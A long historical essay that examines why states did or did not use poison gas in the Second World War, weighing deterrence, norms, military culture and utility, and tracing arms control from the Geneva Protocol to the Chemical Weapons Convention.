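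In early June the Operations Division wrote a paper for Marshall in favour of using gas. The staff expected gas to save American lives and noted that Britain no longer had to fear German retaliation. They thought Japan might gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but "only to a limited extent". They admitted that using gas would weaken moral restraints, but dismissed this concern because they assumed that any future enemy would use chemical and biological weapons on the first day of a war. They proposed that Truman discuss the use of gas with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July, and afterwards with Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader.

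The staff also believed that "a program of education" could win over the public. The polls were somewhat encouraging. In September 1944, 23 per cent of Americans favoured using gas on Japanese cities. In June 1945, 40 per cent favoured using it on the Japanese if that would reduce American casualties, and 49 per cent were opposed. Burt and colleagues treat this as a shift in opinion and suggest that propaganda could have produced a majority. But the second question mentioned American lives and left out cities, so the wording may explain part of the increase.

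Marshall sent the paper to the other chiefs. No reply survives from Admiral Ernest King of the Navy or General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces, and neither saw much value in gas. King thought no chemical agent matched high explosive pound for pound. Arnold had already turned down a plan to spray mustard gas on Japan's rice fields because his staff thought bombing other targets would produce quicker results. Research on destroying crops with chemicals continued with high priority until the end of the war, according to a 1946 official report quoted in Warrior Maven's *America Nearly Attacked Japan With Chemical Weapons in 1945*.

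Only Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, is on record as opposing Marshall. On 20 June 1945 he replied that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first. He may have relied on the late president's promise because it was the argument Marshall would find hardest to answer. In 1944 he had made a different case, telling Roosevelt that gas and biological warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of" and all the known laws of war. He appealed to law even though the United States had not ratified the Protocol.

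Truman was never asked to change the policy. A briefing paper for Potsdam noted that the chiefs had discussed a change informally, and that the decision would have to be made at the highest level because the Allies might object. Burt and colleagues found no sign that anybody raised gas at the conference. The chiefs had begun assembling gas munitions for the Pacific in the spring, but nobody authorised the shipments, and a sustained gas campaign could not have started before November.

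### Allies within the enemy's reach

In *Pressing at the Limits*, an essay on a Jewish appeal to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Moon argues that the political needs of a military coalition determined American gas policy to the end of the war. In the 1930s, American officers could plan as if the United States would decide for itself whether to use gas. During the war it had allies whom the enemy could reach, and their exposure limited what Washington could do.

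The evidence up to May 1945 supports him well. Handy refused gas for the Pacific because of Normandy, and Marshall gave up the idea for Okinawa because of Britain. China was even more exposed. On 28 April 1945 General Albert Wedemeyer, the American commander there, confirmed an agreement with Chiang Kai-shek, apparently without telling the War Department. If Japan gassed Chinese cities, the Allies would reply only with tactical strikes, and only after a joint declaration by both governments. Roosevelt had promised to retaliate throughout the attacker's territory. China, whose suffering had prompted his first warning, now wanted a much more limited response because its civilians would have been the victims of a full gas war.

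The Jewish appeal shows what Moon means by a coalition policy. On 16 September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small and controversial group in Washington, asked the Joint Chiefs to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. Roosevelt had promised to retaliate for gas used on any of the United Nations, and the committee wanted the same protection for Jews. Military advisers warned that Germany would continue the murders, that the threat would lead to unrestricted gas warfare, and that the Allies would have to be ready to carry out the threat. The chiefs replied that the proposal was outside their responsibility. Moon thinks established Jewish organisations would have fared no better, because Jews had no government in the alliance and the promises protected only its members.

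Moon's argument is weaker for the last three months of the war. Retaliation against Britain was no longer a concern, and the Operations Division considered Japanese retaliation in China tolerable. The Allies still mattered, but mainly because Truman would need their agreement. Moon's account therefore better explains why the Army waited until Germany had surrendered than why the United States did not use gas afterwards.

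Bernstein gives more weight to Roosevelt, whose public promises discouraged planners from preparing a serious case for gas while he was alive. Truman would have found it difficult to reverse those promises afterwards. Even Marshall called gas useful but never necessary, and the invasion plans did not depend on it. The United States could have escaped the promises by falsely accusing Japan of using gas first, but a top-secret Army report warned that a "framed incident" probably could not stay hidden for long. Bernstein thinks the loss of prestige and power from breaking the accepted rule would have outweighed the benefits of using gas.

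Burt and colleagues follow the historian Frederic Brown, who thought the main obstacle to using gas was the armed forces' reluctance. Gas was cumbersome, most officers had never trusted it, and the Navy and the air forces believed they could defeat Japan by blockade and bombing. This explanation fits King and Arnold, but not Marshall, MacArthur and Stilwell, who were willing to use gas. Brown's account is compatible with Bernstein's, because a promise not to strike first is easier to keep when half the high command does not want the weapon.

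Fear of Japan itself cannot be ruled out entirely. Bernstein writes that Army planners knew Japan had little gas and could not use it on American troops outside its home islands. But the invasion would have put American troops on those islands. Landing forces crowded on beaches are good targets for gas, as Dill had noted in 1940, and 7,500 tons would have been enough to cause many casualties there. Brown also thought that Americans at the time overrated Japan's capability. Still, the generals who would have led the invasion did not appear worried, so deterrence had largely stopped working on them by June 1945.

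### Questions the surrender left open

The largest unknown is whether Truman would have agreed to use gas. Brown guessed that if the chiefs had asked, Truman "probably would not have demurred", given his decision on the atomic bomb. Bernstein thinks Truman might have given in if the war had lasted into the winter and thousands more Americans had died. Price notes that Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's personal antipathy to gas. Truman later wrote that the atomic bomb, which he had authorised, was "far worse than gas" because it killed civilians wholesale. But with atomic bombs available, he might have seen no need for gas.

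Nobody knows what Stalin or Chiang would have said at the consultation the Army proposed. Chiang had just limited retaliation in China, so he had good reason to oppose American first use. Soviet troops invaded Manchuria in August, which put them within reach of whatever gas the Japanese army still had there. The American public was almost evenly divided over using gas. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, nearly three months before the planned invasion of Japan and before the United States had enough gas in the Pacific to use it for long.

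## Deterrence, norm or lack of readiness: what the cases show

The table compares the five cases. Japan's two enemies have separate rows because Japan treated them differently. Each European power also has its own row because they differed in readiness and in the military pressure they faced.

| Case | Treaty status | Reservation | Enemy's means of reply | Readiness | Pressure to use gas | Outcome |
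|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both parties | None | None | Ready before the invasion | Low | Used |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Japan outside, China a party | None | None of its own; an American threat from 1942 | Enough for an enemy without masks | High at times, as at Yichang | Used |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Both outside | None | Strong, though little of it in the Pacific | Too little for a long exchange | Very high by 1944 | Not used, apart from small breaches |
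| Britain against Germany, 1939–45 | Both parties | Yes | Strong | Poor in 1940, good by 1944 | Very high in 1940, moderate in 1944 | Not used |
| France against Germany, 1939–40 | Both parties | Yes | Strong | Some mustard gas | Very high for a few weeks | Not used |
| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–45 | All parties | None, but a note of 1939 to the same effect | Strong from Britain, uncertain from the Soviet Union | Mustard gas by 1940, tabun from 1942 | Very high from 1944 | No general use; Kerch disputed |
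| Soviet Union against Germany, 1941–45 | Both parties | Yes | Strong | Uncertain | Very high in 1941–42 | Not used |
| United States against Japan, summer 1945 | Both outside; American promise of 1943 | None | Weak, except against China | Largest stock, little of it in the Pacific | High | Not used |

Most of the columns do not separate the states that used gas from those that did not. Italy had joined the Protocol without reservations and used gas, while the United States had not joined and used none. Some of the states that held back had reservations and others did not. The size of a state's stock does not explain use either, since Italy and Japan used gas despite having far less of it than Germany or the United States. Nor does desperation, since Italy was never close to defeat and Germany lost the war without using its tabun.

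The enemy's ability to retaliate is the only factor in the table that fits the outcome in nearly every case. But Ethiopia and China also had few masks, which made gas more useful against them, and Italy claimed that its enemy was not a civilised nation. The same countries would therefore have been gassed whether attackers were guided by fear of retaliation, the usefulness of gas or contempt for the enemy.

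Three cases help to separate these explanations. Japan fought two enemies in the same years with the same army and gas stocks, and used gas only against the one that could not retaliate with it. Nazi leaders despised Soviet soldiers as much as Italy despised Ethiopians, but the Soviet Union had gas and a British promise to retaliate on its behalf, and Germany made no general use of gas there. The United States in 1945 is the only clear case of a state that had gas, had reason to use it, faced a weak enemy and still refrained, but that situation lasted only three months. The cases are also not fully independent, since an American general rejected using gas in the Pacific partly to protect the Normandy landings.

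### Fear of retaliation

*Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) examines the Second World War as a case of chemical deterrence. Fear of retaliation can prevent a gas attack only if the other side has gas, can deliver it, and convinces the would-be attacker that it would do so. These conditions held between Britain and Germany from 1942 at the latest. Japan's recall of gas munitions from its troops in 1944 also fits deterrence.

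Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded Germany's chemical troops, was closer to the weapon than Speer. He wrote for the US Army in 1949 that by the time of the Normandy landings Allied air superiority was overwhelming, and that starting gas warfare "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, cite him as evidence of deterrence. Ochsner mentioned moral and political considerations too, but only to set them aside. A defeated general might well prefer an explanation based on enemy bombers, but his account agrees with what Speer had said three years earlier.

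Exposure to bombing might also explain why American policy before the war was looser than European policy. According to *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*, a post on a personal blog, fear of air attack was the main reason European governments renounced first use, while the United States was out of range and undeterred. This explanation fits the 1930s, when American planners authorised gas from the start of a war, but not Roosevelt's renunciation of first use in 1943, when enemy bombers still could not reach American cities. Moon's later argument about allies within the enemy's reach partly explains that decision.

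The best-known objection to the deterrence explanation comes from the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald. Their 1996 chapter *Norms and Deterrence* lists wars in which states did not use gas although nobody could have replied with it, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. They add the American campaign in the Pacific, where they think gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels.

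Some cases on the list are weaker than others. It includes the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where Soviet forces may have used chemical weapons against civilians. The Pacific belongs on it only from May 1945, because until then Germany could have retaliated in Europe. But Korea and Algeria are enough to show that armies also refrain from using gas for reasons other than fear of retaliation in kind.

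Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation should have deterred gas attacks better than other kinds of attack. Britain and Germany could retaliate against each other's cities and merchant ships too, yet attacks on both went ahead. If the answer is that people dreaded gas, that dread still has to be explained.

A defender of deterrence can reply that threats work best when everybody can see where the line is. Bombing spread from military targets to whole cities by small steps, some of them accidental, and at each step a government could claim that it was doing only slightly more than before. The break between no gas and some gas is much clearer. This is a good reply, but it relies partly on the norm against gas. The break was partly physical, since gas needs its own shells and causes distinctive injuries, but it also depended on governments having spent decades describing gas as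 a separate kind of weapon. Where they had not agreed on a boundary, as with tear gas and sneezing smoke, the line was much less clear, and Japan exploited this.

### How gas became a weapon apart

Armies and the public have often objected to new weapons, from the crossbow onwards, but usually got used to them. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (1997) asks why gas kept a special moral stigma. His chapter with Tannenwald traces the stigma to a series of historical accidents.

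Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells that nobody had yet developed, largely because they thought the ban would not matter much. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas services, especially in Britain and the United States, exaggerated what gas could do. The industry wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals, and the gas services wanted money to keep their departments open. Opponents of gas spread the same frightening stories, so hardly anybody corrected them, and the campaign ended up strengthening the demand for a ban.

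At the Washington conference the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for a complete ban on first use against the advice of his experts. He was prepared to accept the same limits on gas as on other weapons if he met stiff resistance, but he did not. The other delegates thought the ban only repeated earlier ones and was harmless because it left them free to prepare for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald doubt that states would have agreed to this ban or the Geneva Protocol without the Hague Declaration, even though the declaration had not stopped a single gas attack.

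Historians commonly list unprepared armies as a cause of non-use, beside mutual warnings and general abhorrence, but Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of preparation needs explaining too. On their account, the norm had most of its effect before 1939, when legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming standard equipment. Without that opposition, they think, gas would quite possibly have become an ordinary munition that could be fired without special permission. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, contrasts gas with machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines, which also appeared on a large scale in the First World War and soon became mainstays of every major armed force. States used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought between 1918 and 1990.

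Armies might have neglected gas simply because they found it a nuisance, and the norm against it was still weak between the wars. In the Senate debate on the Protocol, Senator David Reed could openly defend gas as a kinder way to fight "the next savage race". Price and Tannenwald point out that neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s defended gas as humane, and they take this as a sign that the norm had hardened. Their claim about Italy is only roughly true, because Mussolini had told his delegate to say that the gas disabled men for a few hours.

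Price and Tannenwald also argue that the norm failed where it did because it developed as a mark of conduct among "civilized" states. In their view, this made it harder for those states to gas one another and easier to gas people they placed outside the group. The Hague Declaration already had this form, since it bound its parties only towards one another. Italy told the League that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

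This argument is persuasive about Ethiopia, where the law plainly applied and European governments did little. As a general theory it is hard to refute, because both the use of gas in Africa and its absence in Europe count as evidence for the norm. The Eastern Front is the best test, and the theory fits poorly there, since Nazi contempt for Soviet soldiers did not lead to general use of gas against them.

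Even people who accept a norm may be willing to break it when it conflicts with another. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, draws on psychological research into protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary gains. Most people would find it unthinkable to gas an enemy to save money. But if they must choose between using gas and letting their own soldiers die, both options violate a protected value, and the ban constrains them much less. Dolan's example is General Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against the Japanese.

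The limits Marshall put on his own proposal suggest that he did not see gas as just another munition, even though he thought it no less humane than flamethrowers. In the British memorandum of 1940, General Dill similarly weighed the country's survival against its pledge and chose survival. If Dolan is right, a norm against a weapon is least reliable in emergencies, when governments most need the norm.

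### What armies wanted

Fear of retaliation and international law also applied to city bombing and submarine warfare, yet restraint failed in both. Germany dropped its limits on submarine attacks within a year and Britain gave up its own on bombing, while the limit on gas survived. Legro's book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), on restraint between Britain and Germany, and his article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) centre on this comparison.

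Legro first asks whether the rules differed in strength, which he judges by how specific they were, how long they had lasted and how widely states accepted them. The submarine rules were quite specific, since a 1936 agreement, which Germany had joined, required a submarine to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Rules for air warfare drafted at The Hague in 1923 never became a treaty. The strength of the rules therefore cannot explain why the limits on submarine and air warfare both collapsed, or why the limit on gas held.

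His answer is organisational culture, the settled beliefs of an armed force about how wars should be fought and with what weapons. The German navy saw submarines as a way to cut off Britain's trade, and rules that protected merchant ships got in the way. The Royal Air Force owed much of its independence to the claim that bombing could win wars. Neither the British nor the German army had built its plans around gas, and most officers saw it as an awkward addition to the fighting they had trained for. The services that operated submarines and bombers constantly argued for them to leaders, while gas had few advocates of comparable influence.

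This also helps to explain why accidents had different consequences. When German bombs fell on central London in August 1940, apparently by mistake, the RAF bombed Berlin the following night. Germany did not retaliate after the accident with Polish mustard gas at Jasło. It had little need to, but an army waiting for a chance to use gas would hardly have ignored this one.

The American evidence also supports Legro, since the Chemical Warfare Service had far less influence than the Navy and the Army Air Forces, which saw little use for gas.

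Japan is the hardest case for this theory. An army's culture doesn't change from one enemy to the next, so although culture may have delayed Japan's use of gas in China, it cannot explain why Japan treated its two enemies differently.

It is also hard to say where an army's culture comes from. Officers may have disliked gas because it blew back on their own men at Loos, because they thought it dishonourable, or because politicians kept telling them they would probably never be allowed to use it. Price and Tannenwald would count the last two reasons as effects of the norm. In Legro's account, culture shapes a state's preferences, but he doesn't deny that other things, including fear of retaliation, matter.

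### Whether gas was worth using

All these explanations assume that gas was worth having. In a 2020 essay in the *Collections* series on his blog, ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues instead that strong armies gave up gas because it works badly for them, and that morality had little to do with it.

His main argument is that protection against gas is cheap. Only heavy armour protects a soldier against high explosive, and nothing a person can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. A modern gas mask and protective suit together cost about 500 dollars, less than the soldier's rifle, and make most of an enemy's gas useless. Killing many people in the open also takes large quantities of gas. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway, in conditions close to ideal for an attacker, and killed 12 people. An army in the field would need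 tons, and many nerve agents do not keep well in storage.

Gas also hinders armies that depend on movement. Devereaux uses the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting, in which troops survive by hiding and dispersing, and attack by going round the enemy's strong points before the defence can react. Contaminated ground slows such attacks. Gas is still useful to armies that lack the equipment or training to fight this way, which tend to dig in and often face enemies without protection. Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian infantry attacking in mass, and the Syrian government used it in long sieges.

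Devereaux thinks that by 1941 every major power in the Second World War had already escalated as far as it could by other means. He finds it hard to believe that any of them would have refrained from using gas if it had considered gas a war-winning weapon. He gives the example of Stalin when the Germans were close to Moscow, since neither conscience nor fear of escalation is likely to have restrained him much then. The advice that the British chiefs of staff gave Churchill in 1944 partly supports this view.

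But he goes too far in writing that the combatants never found a situation in which gas was an advantage. Italian commanders used it successfully to break up retreats, and it saved the Japanese garrison at Yichang. Price and Tannenwald note that soldiers have disagreed about the value of gas since the First World War, and that armed forces have often judged it useful.

Allison and Herzog give a narrower and more convincing account of when gas is militarily useful. Targets have to be crowded, unable to move and poorly protected. Troops landing on a beach meet at least the first two conditions, and the temptation to use gas in the Second World War was strongest at landings, whether actual (Normandy in 1944) or expected (southern England in 1940 and Japan in 1945). Germany had mustard gas and tabun in June 1944, and contaminating the beaches would have hindered its enemies far more than its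 own troops. Allied soldiers had masks, which made an attack less useful but not worthless. Low military value therefore doesn't explain German restraint in Normandy very well, but Ochsner's fear for the German cities does.

The argument is stronger for the United States, which could win by other means. Marshall thought gas useful but unnecessary. Devereaux likewise argues that modern armies fighting weaker ones might find gas effective but already have something better.

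He also infers that bans last only when the weapon is nearly useless to powerful states, since several great military powers refuse to sign treaties against landmines and cluster bombs but have been destroying their gas. This seriously challenges anyone who treats the Geneva Protocol as a model, but a weapon's usefulness can change. Armies improve the weapons they expect to use, and they had moral and legal reasons not to expect to use gas. Germany's nerve agents show how much room for improvement there was. So the low value of gas may be partly a result of the norm and not only a rival explanation for it.

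### Counting the wars

In 2019, Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar tried to settle the dispute between norms and deterrence with statistics. They took their data on gas from James Morrow and Hyeran Jo's dataset on violations of the laws of war, and their list of wars between states from the Correlates of War project. The study excluded civil wars, including Syria's.

For every year of a war they treated each pair of enemies as two observations, one for each side's opportunity to gas the other. They used factor analysis, which combines several related indicators into one score, to compare deterrence and norms as explanations, and controlled for variables such as population, industry, military spending, alliances and whether the states were democracies. They then estimated the probability of use with a form of logistic regression that works even when a variable predicts the outcome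 perfectly, which they needed because no democracy in the data had gassed another. Among states that had chemical weapons, they found that norms explained non-use better than deterrence did. They acknowledged that their measures of norm strength were experimental.

Allison and Herzog replied in the same journal, the *Nonproliferation Review*, that the data could not support this. The study reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use in wars between 1900 and 2000. Allison and Herzog found that the dataset ends in 1990, which leaves out the 1991 Gulf War, and that 222 is the number of pairs of states at war, whether or not they used gas.

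Only 29 of the 222 pairs met the study's own threshold for a confirmed violation. Six of those had nothing to do with verified gas attacks. They included dum-dum bullets, attempted biological warfare and a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union in 1945, which the dataset's own source says did not happen. The remaining 23 pairs came from four wars:

| War | Pairs with confirmed gas use |
|---|---|
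| First World War | 18 |
| Italy and Ethiopia, and Japan and China | 3 |
| Iran and Iraq | 2 |

These numbers are a poor basis for choosing between theories. The 18 pairs from the First World War represent fewer than 18 separate decisions, because a state that has decided to gas one member of an alliance has largely decided about the others. Allison and Herzog therefore prefer to count each state's first use in each conflict. The First World War also makes deterrence look much weaker in such data, since most of the recorded users were fighting enemies that had gas. But the trench war suggests that fear of retaliation can prevent little once both sides have started using gas.

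Norms are also hard to measure. If the number of states in treaties is the measure of their strength, it rises over the same decades in which armies became more mobile, protection improved and nuclear weapons appeared. A regression on four wars can hardly separate the effects of these changes. Allison and Herzog add that gas was already rarely used in wars between states long before the treaties multiplied. They also note that the study assumes every state with gas would use it unless fear or principle stopped it. They think many states did not use gas because they had better weapons.

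In their own count, which runs to 2019, gas use moves from wars between states to civil wars, attacks on civilians and assassinations. Norms against killing civilians are among the most widely accepted, so the people most likely to use gas may also be those who care least about such norms. But the count doesn't prove that military usefulness explains the pattern either, since rebels and civilians lack both protection and the means to retaliate. Both sides in the exchange sensibly call for more case studies.

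### How the reasons worked together

The explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests because they apply at different stages of a decision. In peacetime, the norm and the habits of armies limited how much gas governments bought, how far soldiers trained with it and how often it appeared in war plans. As a result, when war came, using gas required a leader's permission and a public excuse, whereas a battery commander could fire high explosive whenever he saw a target.

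The norm also gave governments a reason not to use gas first. The British officer responsible for home defence in 1940 worried about losing the benefits of having kept the pledge, and American staff officers in 1945 doubted that they could keep a faked Japanese attack secret. Both arguments held even if the officers themselves did not find gas immoral, because neutral governments, allies and the public would care.

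The right to retaliate let states respect the norm without giving up their chemical weapons. Britain could hold large stocks of gas and publicly threaten Germany with it without appearing to abandon its treaty promise. The exact legal form mattered less, since Germany obtained the same right with a diplomatic note and the United States issued its threats without being bound by the treaty. But all three governments promised not to use gas first and threatened to reply if attacked with it, and the two positions reinforced each other. Stocks without the promise would have given the enemy a reason to strike first, while Ethiopia had made the promise but had no gas with which to retaliate.

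Uncertainty about the enemy could strengthen deterrence, as Ambros's warning about tabun may have done, or weaken it. In July 1944 Churchill did not know that Germany had nerve agents, and his belief in a twentyfold advantage made him readier to use gas. Advisers who knew no more about tabun than he did stopped him by advising that gas would not help.

The importance of these reasons varied from case to case. Fear of retaliation was probably decisive for Japan against the United States and for Germany in the last two years of the war. Britain in 1944 and the United States in 1945 had less to fear, and the lack of military need, Roosevelt's promise and the reluctance of the other services mattered more. Britain was not tested in 1940 because Germany did not land, and Japan's surrender in 1945 ended the American debate. Non-use over the six years was therefore partly a result of luck, not only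 of steady restraint.

### When restraint held

Five conditions recur in the cases where states did not use gas. None is sufficient alone, and only the first comes close to being necessary. Researchers can check each one for other weapons or periods.

1. The victim or a committed ally can reply in kind, and the attacker believes it. To check this, ask whether the weapons exist, whether they are close enough to use, and whether anybody has said publicly what would trigger them. Japan used gas in China after Roosevelt's threat of 1942 because the first two answers were weak. The United States in 1945 is the exception: it held back although the enemy could hardly reply.

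2. Others can see the use and identify the user. The question is how soon a victim could produce proof that a sceptical government would accept. Mustard burns and shell fragments usually answered it, but smoke in a sealed quarry did not. Ethiopia had good evidence within weeks and it made no difference, so visibility helps only if somebody is willing to act on it.

3. Few people can decide to use the weapon. Ask who holds the authority, and whether a commander in difficulty could act without it. The American president took control in November 1942, and Tokyo withdrew munitions from its troops to keep control. Badoglio dropped mustard gas before Mussolini had authorised it, and Japanese soldiers on Guadalcanal released toxic smoke on their own initiative.

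4. The state can reach its aims with other weapons. Ask what its planners expect to lose by leaving this one unused. Germany had little need of gas in 1940 and the United States could manage without it in 1945, whereas the garrison at Yichang could not. Germany in its last year could not win by any means and still refrained, which suggests that a strong enough fear of retaliation can make up for the absence of this condition.

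5. The armed forces do not depend on the weapon. Look at budgets, training and war plans, and at whether a service's independence or prestige rests on it. The contrast here is with the German submarine arm and the RAF's bombers, whose commanders had every reason to press for fewer limits. Dependence can also develop during a war, as some Japanese officers feared in 1937.

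## From the right to retaliate to a ban on possession, 1945–2026

The Geneva Protocol and its reservations were the same after the Second World War as they had been in 1939. Parties could still make and store gas, and many could still answer a gas attack in kind. For the next four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union kept far deadlier agents than either had owned during the war.

### Cold War stocks

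Both countries copied the German nerve agents. The Soviet Union took equipment from Dyhernfurth and later made sarin at Volgograd. American factories made sarin in the 1950s and then VX, an oily nerve agent that clings to surfaces and kills through the skin. Zanders, Hersh and colleagues (2001), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, put the American stock at 31,496 US tons (about 28,600 tonnes) in 1990, before large-scale destruction began. The four countries that had declared stocks by 2000 (the United States, Russia, India and South Korea) reported a total of 69,863 tonnes, including about 40,000 tonnes that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. The total was a little over half the weight of all the gas used in the First World War, but much of it was nerve agent.

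Outsiders had to estimate the size of the Soviet stock until 1987, when Moscow announced that it had no more than 50,000 tons. Some Western estimates had been several times higher. These estimates were a useful argument for keeping American gas in West Germany. The Protocol did not require either side to correct the other's estimates.

The superpowers never fought each other directly, and both had nuclear weapons, so the Protocol can hardly explain why they did not use gas on each other. Gas was used in smaller wars. Egypt, which had joined the Protocol without a reservation, dropped it on royalist villages in Yemen in the 1960s and denied doing so. The villagers had no gas to retaliate with, and no government punished Egypt.

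### The American ratification

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate, 22 years after Truman had withdrawn it. He repeated the promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first and extended it to incapacitating ones. He gave up biological weapons entirely, even for retaliation.

The main obstacle was Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas against soldiers in bunkers and herbicides against forests and crops. On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for a resolution that treated both as contrary to the Protocol's rule. Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against it, and 36 states, including Britain and France, abstained. In 1970 Britain partly reversed its 1930 position by deciding that CS, the newer tear gas it was using in Northern Ireland, fell outside the Protocol.

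The Senate approved the Protocol in December 1974, after the Ford administration had offered to restrict tear gas and herbicides as a matter of national policy without conceding that the treaty covered them. President Ford's order of 8 April 1975 gave up first use of herbicides in war, except around bases, and first use of tear gas in war, except in defensive situations to save lives. The United States became a party on 10 April.

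ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*, a table of the parties, shows that the American reservation, like the Dutch one, covers only chemical agents. It releases the United States from the ban on those agents if an enemy violates the Protocol, but it does not limit the ban to wars against other parties. The United States therefore joined on nearly the same terms that Roosevelt had announced in 1943, but it was now bound to other governments by treaty.

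### The Iran–Iraq war

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Both states had belonged to the Protocol for about half a century, Iran without a reservation and Iraq with a party clause and a release clause on the British model. Iraq was using mustard gas by 1983, and in 1984 it became the first country to use a nerve agent, tabun, in battle. It later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard, 600 of sarin and 140 of tabun, a total roughly seven times the usual estimate for Italy's use in Ethiopia. Iraq fired most of this at Iranian infantry, who often attacked in large numbers. Estimates of Iranian gas casualties are in the tens of thousands.

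Iran had an unusually clear right to retaliate. Iraq's release clause applied in both directions, as Britain's had with Germany, so Iraq's first attack freed Iran from the ban towards Iraq. But Iran had no gas ready. It threatened to retaliate, and in late 1987 its prime minister announced that it was making chemical weapons. After the war, Iran told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that it had built a capability late in the conflict but had never used it. UN investigators examined Iraqi soldiers with mustard injuries in 1987 and could not establish whose gas had caused them. Iraq's own shells, or gas that blew back, may have caused some of the injuries.

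Many writers attribute Iran's restraint to Ayatollah Khomeini's religious objections to gas. His objections may well have delayed the programme, but a government that started one anyway had not ruled gas out. A simpler explanation for the early years is that Iran had no chemical weapons. By the time it had any, its army was losing and Iraq could have answered with far more gas. Iraqi missiles were also hitting Tehran in the spring of 1988, and many residents fled for fear that the next ones would carry gas.

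The worst single attack was on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Iraqi aircraft gassed the town on 16 March 1988 and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians. American officials suggested at the time that Iran shared the blame, but no good evidence for this has emerged.

Other governments had known about the gas for years. The UN Secretary-General sent specialists to Iran in March 1984, and within weeks they confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month without naming a user. It first named Iraq in a statement in March 1986. In May 1988, after Halabja, it passed a resolution addressed to both sides. The Council waited until August 1988, when the fighting had stopped, to promise to consider "appropriate and effective measures" against future use. It never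 imposed sanctions on Iraq for the gas attacks.

The reason was much the same as in 1936, when France put its hopes of an alliance with Italy ahead of Ethiopia. Western, Soviet and Arab governments feared an Iranian victory, and several were arming Iraq or lending it money. In March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas, and that November it restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq.

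Iraq denied using gas until July 1988, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it and claimed that Iran had used gas first. If Iran had done so, Iraq's reservation would have made Iraq's attacks lawful, and under the reservation Iraq could judge for itself whether Iran had.

The war did lead governments to strengthen the rules. In 1985 several Western governments began to co-ordinate export controls, after it emerged that their own companies had sold Iraq ingredients for its gas. In 1987 the United Nations set up a standing arrangement for the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks. According to Zanders, the Protocol was its legal basis. In January 1989 governments met in Paris in response to the war and to the growing number of states able to make gas. *Geneva Protocol*, a page by the American Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that they reaffirmed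 the ban and urged other states to join the Protocol.

Iraq had used gas on Iran, but it did not use gas on the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in 1991. Coalition members had chemical and nuclear weapons and had threatened severe retaliation. Japan had made a similar distinction between China and the United States. However, the coalition's troops were also well protected and the ground war lasted only 100 hours, which may also explain Iraq's restraint.

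### "Never under any circumstances"

Two later treaties banned possession of biological and chemical weapons, which the Protocol had not done. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, after more than a decade of formal talks in Geneva, on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997.

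The parties to the 1972 treaty undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The parties to the 1993 treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to have chemical weapons, use them or make military preparations to use them. Zanders contrasts these commitments with the Protocol, whose parties made their promise to each other. Under the newer treaties each state commits itself separately, so its duties continue whatever another state does, whether or not that state is a party.

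The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention leaves no right to retaliate with gas, because it bans both the use of gas and the stocks, filled shells and crew training needed for it. A state cannot restore the right when it joins, because the treaty does not allow reservations to its articles. A party that thinks it needs gas again has to withdraw, giving 90 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that made this necessary.

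The first article of the 1972 treaty does not mention use. Its drafters relied on the Protocol to ban use, but some states had reserved the right to retaliate when they joined the Protocol. Such a state could in theory have argued that it was allowed to answer a biological attack with biological weapons, although the treaty already banned possessing them. The parties closed this loophole in 1996 by agreeing that the treaty effectively bans use too.

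The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every state able to make them had joined the treaty. In May 1991, shortly before the talks ended, President Bush dropped that condition and promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, once the treaty was in force. It could give up chemical retaliation more easily than most states because it could rely on its conventional and nuclear forces. Israel and Egypt, which had more to fear from their neighbours, did not join.

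Both treaties had to deal with Viviani's 1920 objection that ordinary industry can produce gas. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme until the country collapsed. Russia admitted this in 1992.

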